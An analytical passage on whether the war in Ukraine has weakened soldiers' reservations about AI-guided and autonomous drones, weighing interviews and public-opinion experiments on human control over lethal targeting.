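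In December 2025, Zinkevych didn't want AI even to drive an attack robot from one point to another. Just four months later, in April 2026, he insisted only that a human make the final decision. He may have softened his position slightly, but the later statement is a single quoted remark, and a commander who rejects self-driving robots would also reject robots that choose whom to kill.

In September 2025, Volkov of the Khartia Brigade doubted recognition software. By the end of the year, Serhii and the brigade's captain were praising the Bumblebee, though the captain still had doubts about most other AI weapons. These men served in the same brigade and faced the same enemy, so their views probably differed more because of the product than because of the pressure of war.

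The clearest change is in the position of an official, Fedorov. As digital minister he put remote control before autonomy, but by spring 2026 he was describing autonomous weapons as the only route to security. His statements are not evidence of soldiers' opinions, though he has far more power than any pilot to decide what soldiers may use.

### Research on threat and support

Experiments with civilians suggest that people can become more willing to accept autonomous weapons if they see a good reason for them. Galliott and Wyatt describe a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed such weapons at first. Opposition was 27 per cent when the weapons protected American troops and worked better than remotely operated ones.

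The weapons in the second case offered both protection and better performance, and the figures don't show how much each contributed to this large difference. The difference is therefore uncertain evidence that a desperate war would change minds. Horowitz's respondents could also take the better performance for granted, whereas Ukrainian crews find out for themselves whether a drone works. Several of those who tested AI guidance in 2024 and 2025 decided that it didn't work well enough. The experiment suggests that support among soldiers would grow as the software improves, even if the danger they face stays the same.

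The enemy's identity seems to affect support for autonomous weapons less than targeting risks do. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports on an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This made no significant difference to support. Information about targeting risks, such as the danger of attacking the wrong people, did affect it, and in a similar way in all four countries. If Ukrainians respond like these civilians, Russia's being an aggressor would change their views less than evidence about how often the software attacks the wrong people.

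The most recent large survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), also found only a weak link with threat. It covered 9,000 people in nine countries, not including Ukraine, in January 2026. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

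In Finland, Italy, Spain and Germany, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI in general. In Finland, each extra point of distrust went with about 0.05 points more support, so complete distrust would go with only 0.3 points more support than complete trust. A similar calculation gives a difference of about one point for attitudes to military force and 2.7 points for believing that AI benefits society.

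The defence system that kills without human intervention received the least support in every country. That includes Finland, which borders Russia, and Taiwan, which faces a threat from China. People there were still particularly uneasy about this use despite living near a threat, though that is different from being under attack.

Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is powerful also expect rival countries to use it. If so, people can be alarmed by autonomous weapons and still want to have them. Brovdi's warning therefore does not show that he opposes every autonomous drone his own forces might use.

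The closest Ukrainian experiment dealt with the war as a whole. In July 2022, *At any cost* asked 1,160 Ukrainians to compare strategies that differed in how much territory and political independence Ukraine would keep, how many soldiers and civilians would die, and how likely a nuclear attack was. Respondents did not trade independence or territory for fewer deaths or a lower nuclear risk.

People who put independence so far ahead of losses might also accept an autonomous weapon that sometimes killed Ukrainian soldiers, if they believed it would help Ukraine win. But someone willing to suffer any losses rather than surrender territory could still refuse to let a machine choose whom to kill. The respondents also judged strategies for the whole country, and few would have to decide how to use a particular drone.

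There appears to be no published experiment that directly tests Ukrainians' views on autonomous weapons. Researchers could randomly assign soldiers to three groups. One group would read that, without autonomy, jamming would save a Russian target, another would read that the software makes fewer mistakes than pilots, and the third would read neither statement. Comparing their answers would separate the effect of need from that of performance.

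### Did necessity change soldiers' minds?

If the war had changed soldiers' minds, some should remember thinking differently, and crews should be most accepting of the software where they need it most. No serving soldier has publicly described a change of mind. Yurii comes closest. He treats the war itself as a reason to set objections aside, but he doesn't say what he thought before it. Kryvolap contrasts wartime with peacetime more directly, but he was not describing a change in soldiers' views.

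Events in 2024 suggest that need alone was not enough to keep crews using AI guidance. They badly needed a way past Russian jammers, but by Sakharchuk's account they lost interest in AI guidance that spring because the cheap kits worked badly. By November demand was high again, and according to a deputy defence minister, several dozen Ukrainian systems were on the market.

Necessity may therefore better explain why crews try the software than why they keep using it. Necessity also fits Mex's account, since he uses terminal guidance for targets he could not otherwise hit. But he never said he had once objected to it, and a soldier can adopt a useful tool without changing his principles.

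### Did the supporters ever have doubts?

Another possibility is that the soldiers who now speak in favour of autonomy would have done so before the war. Even in peacetime, 13 per cent of cadets in Australia were fully willing to deploy beside a robot that could use force independently, although the technology barely existed.

Even if the war had changed nobody's mind, that share of the roughly 20 Ukrainian soldiers quoted on these weapons would be two or three enthusiasts. There are about two, counting both Ievlev and Yurii. The match is partly luck, since neither group is a random sample and the questions differed. Still, a few Ukrainian supporters are not by themselves evidence that the war has weakened soldiers' reservations.

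In Estonia, the optimists tended to be those who had used unmanned systems. People who are already comfortable with machines may seek out such work, or the work may make them more comfortable. To find out which matters more in Ukraine, researchers could question recruits at a drone school before their first flight and again a year later. Interviews with experienced pilots can't show which matters more, because both may already have happened.

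This explanation works less well for people who still object. Zinkevych has experience with robots and needs them, which might have won him over, but he remains one of the strongest critics of letting them make decisions.

### Has the meaning of human control changed?

Soldiers might also keep the same principle but use it to rule out fewer weapons. A pilot who said in 2022 that a human decides could have meant that a person controls the drone until impact, but by 2026 could mean only that a person chose its target. Soldiers would then give the same answer in interviews even though they had come to accept more autonomous weapons.

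Acceptance of terminal guidance is not very convincing evidence that the war has weakened reservations, because the Australian figures suggest that most peacetime soldiers would have accepted a drone with this feature. The strongest evidence of a change is that crews now routinely launch drones they expect to be unable to stop at the end of the flight. This practice falls short of the standard Bondar described, unless that standard applied only to weapons that choose their own targets.

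Something similar may be happening with groups of drones. Euromaidan Press reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions with Swarmer's software, which can set the order in which the drones strike. No soldier seems to have objected in public. Crews may regard the order of attack as a technical matter as long as a person has chosen the targets, even though that order can determine who is hit and who has time to escape.

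A more important change would be if soldiers began to treat instructions given before launch as a human decision about each target. InternetUA, summarising a Financial Times report in September 2026, described Ukrainian drones that can recognise dozens of types of military object. The operator sets the parameters before launch, and the system then helps to find and classify targets. InternetUA presents this as proof that automation does not exclude people.

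The description leaves open whether a person also approves each attack. If no one does, the drone resembles the Australian robot that makes preprogrammed decisions about force in set areas. Only about half the cadets were willing to serve beside that robot. If Ukrainian soldiers widely accepted such a drone and described it as being under ordinary human control, that would be good evidence that their idea of control had changed. So far, mainly journalists and developers have described it that way.

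The same report says that the time between finding a target and attacking it has fallen from about 20 minutes early in the war to under two minutes for some tasks, and sometimes to a few seconds. A person may still approve the target but can check much less in a few seconds. Human control could therefore weaken without anyone proposing to give it up or noticing when it happened.

### Do soldiers still object but go along?

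Finally, soldiers may have kept their reservations, but the war may have made those reservations irrelevant to what armies do. In that case, people who object to autonomous weapons would still build, order or launch them. Bigun partly fits this description because he keeps making guidance modules despite his misgivings, but he is a manufacturer, not a soldier.

Brovdi might be the best military example, because he warns about autonomous drones while commanding the forces most likely to use them. But 24 Kanal writes that a human still makes the decisions and controls the drones, so his warning conflicts with his role as their commander only if his units are using weapons that select people as targets.

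President Zelenskyy has expressed a similar worry. According to Shyrokun's *A year until war without people?* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026), he argued that Ukraine needs peace before the two armies reach the point where AI makes battlefield decisions. He treated this as a danger the war is bringing closer, even though his government pays for much of the technology.

Soldiers' accounts of their own units suggest that reservations still matter in practice. The commander who spoke to InternetUA about the Bakhmut test said his pilots used only semi-autonomous drones. An association of Ukrainian arms manufacturers told Shyrokun that in most combat systems the commander or operator still makes the final decision to open fire. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and manufacturers have an interest in reassuring the public, but their account agrees with the commander's.

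Zinkevych's unit restricts autonomy more than the rules appear to require. The reported ban covers full autonomy and letting a machine make the final check on a target, but it does not seem to forbid a robot from driving itself to its position. Zinkevych refused to allow even that in December 2025, so the commander's own doubts determine how at least one unit uses its robots.

The Hornet could be an exception. If Barros is right that it can select a target without a connection to its pilot, and crews use it that way, thousands of strikes may have gone beyond what soldiers say they accept. Nobody has published an interview with a Hornet crew about this. Such an interview would be better evidence of whether the reservations still hold than another general statement that humans must decide.

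Fedorov could probably relax the ministry's internal rule on his own authority, which may provide a further test. If crews still approved each target afterwards, their own reservations would have to be part of the reason. If they stopped within a few months, the rule would seem to have been their main reason for approving targets.
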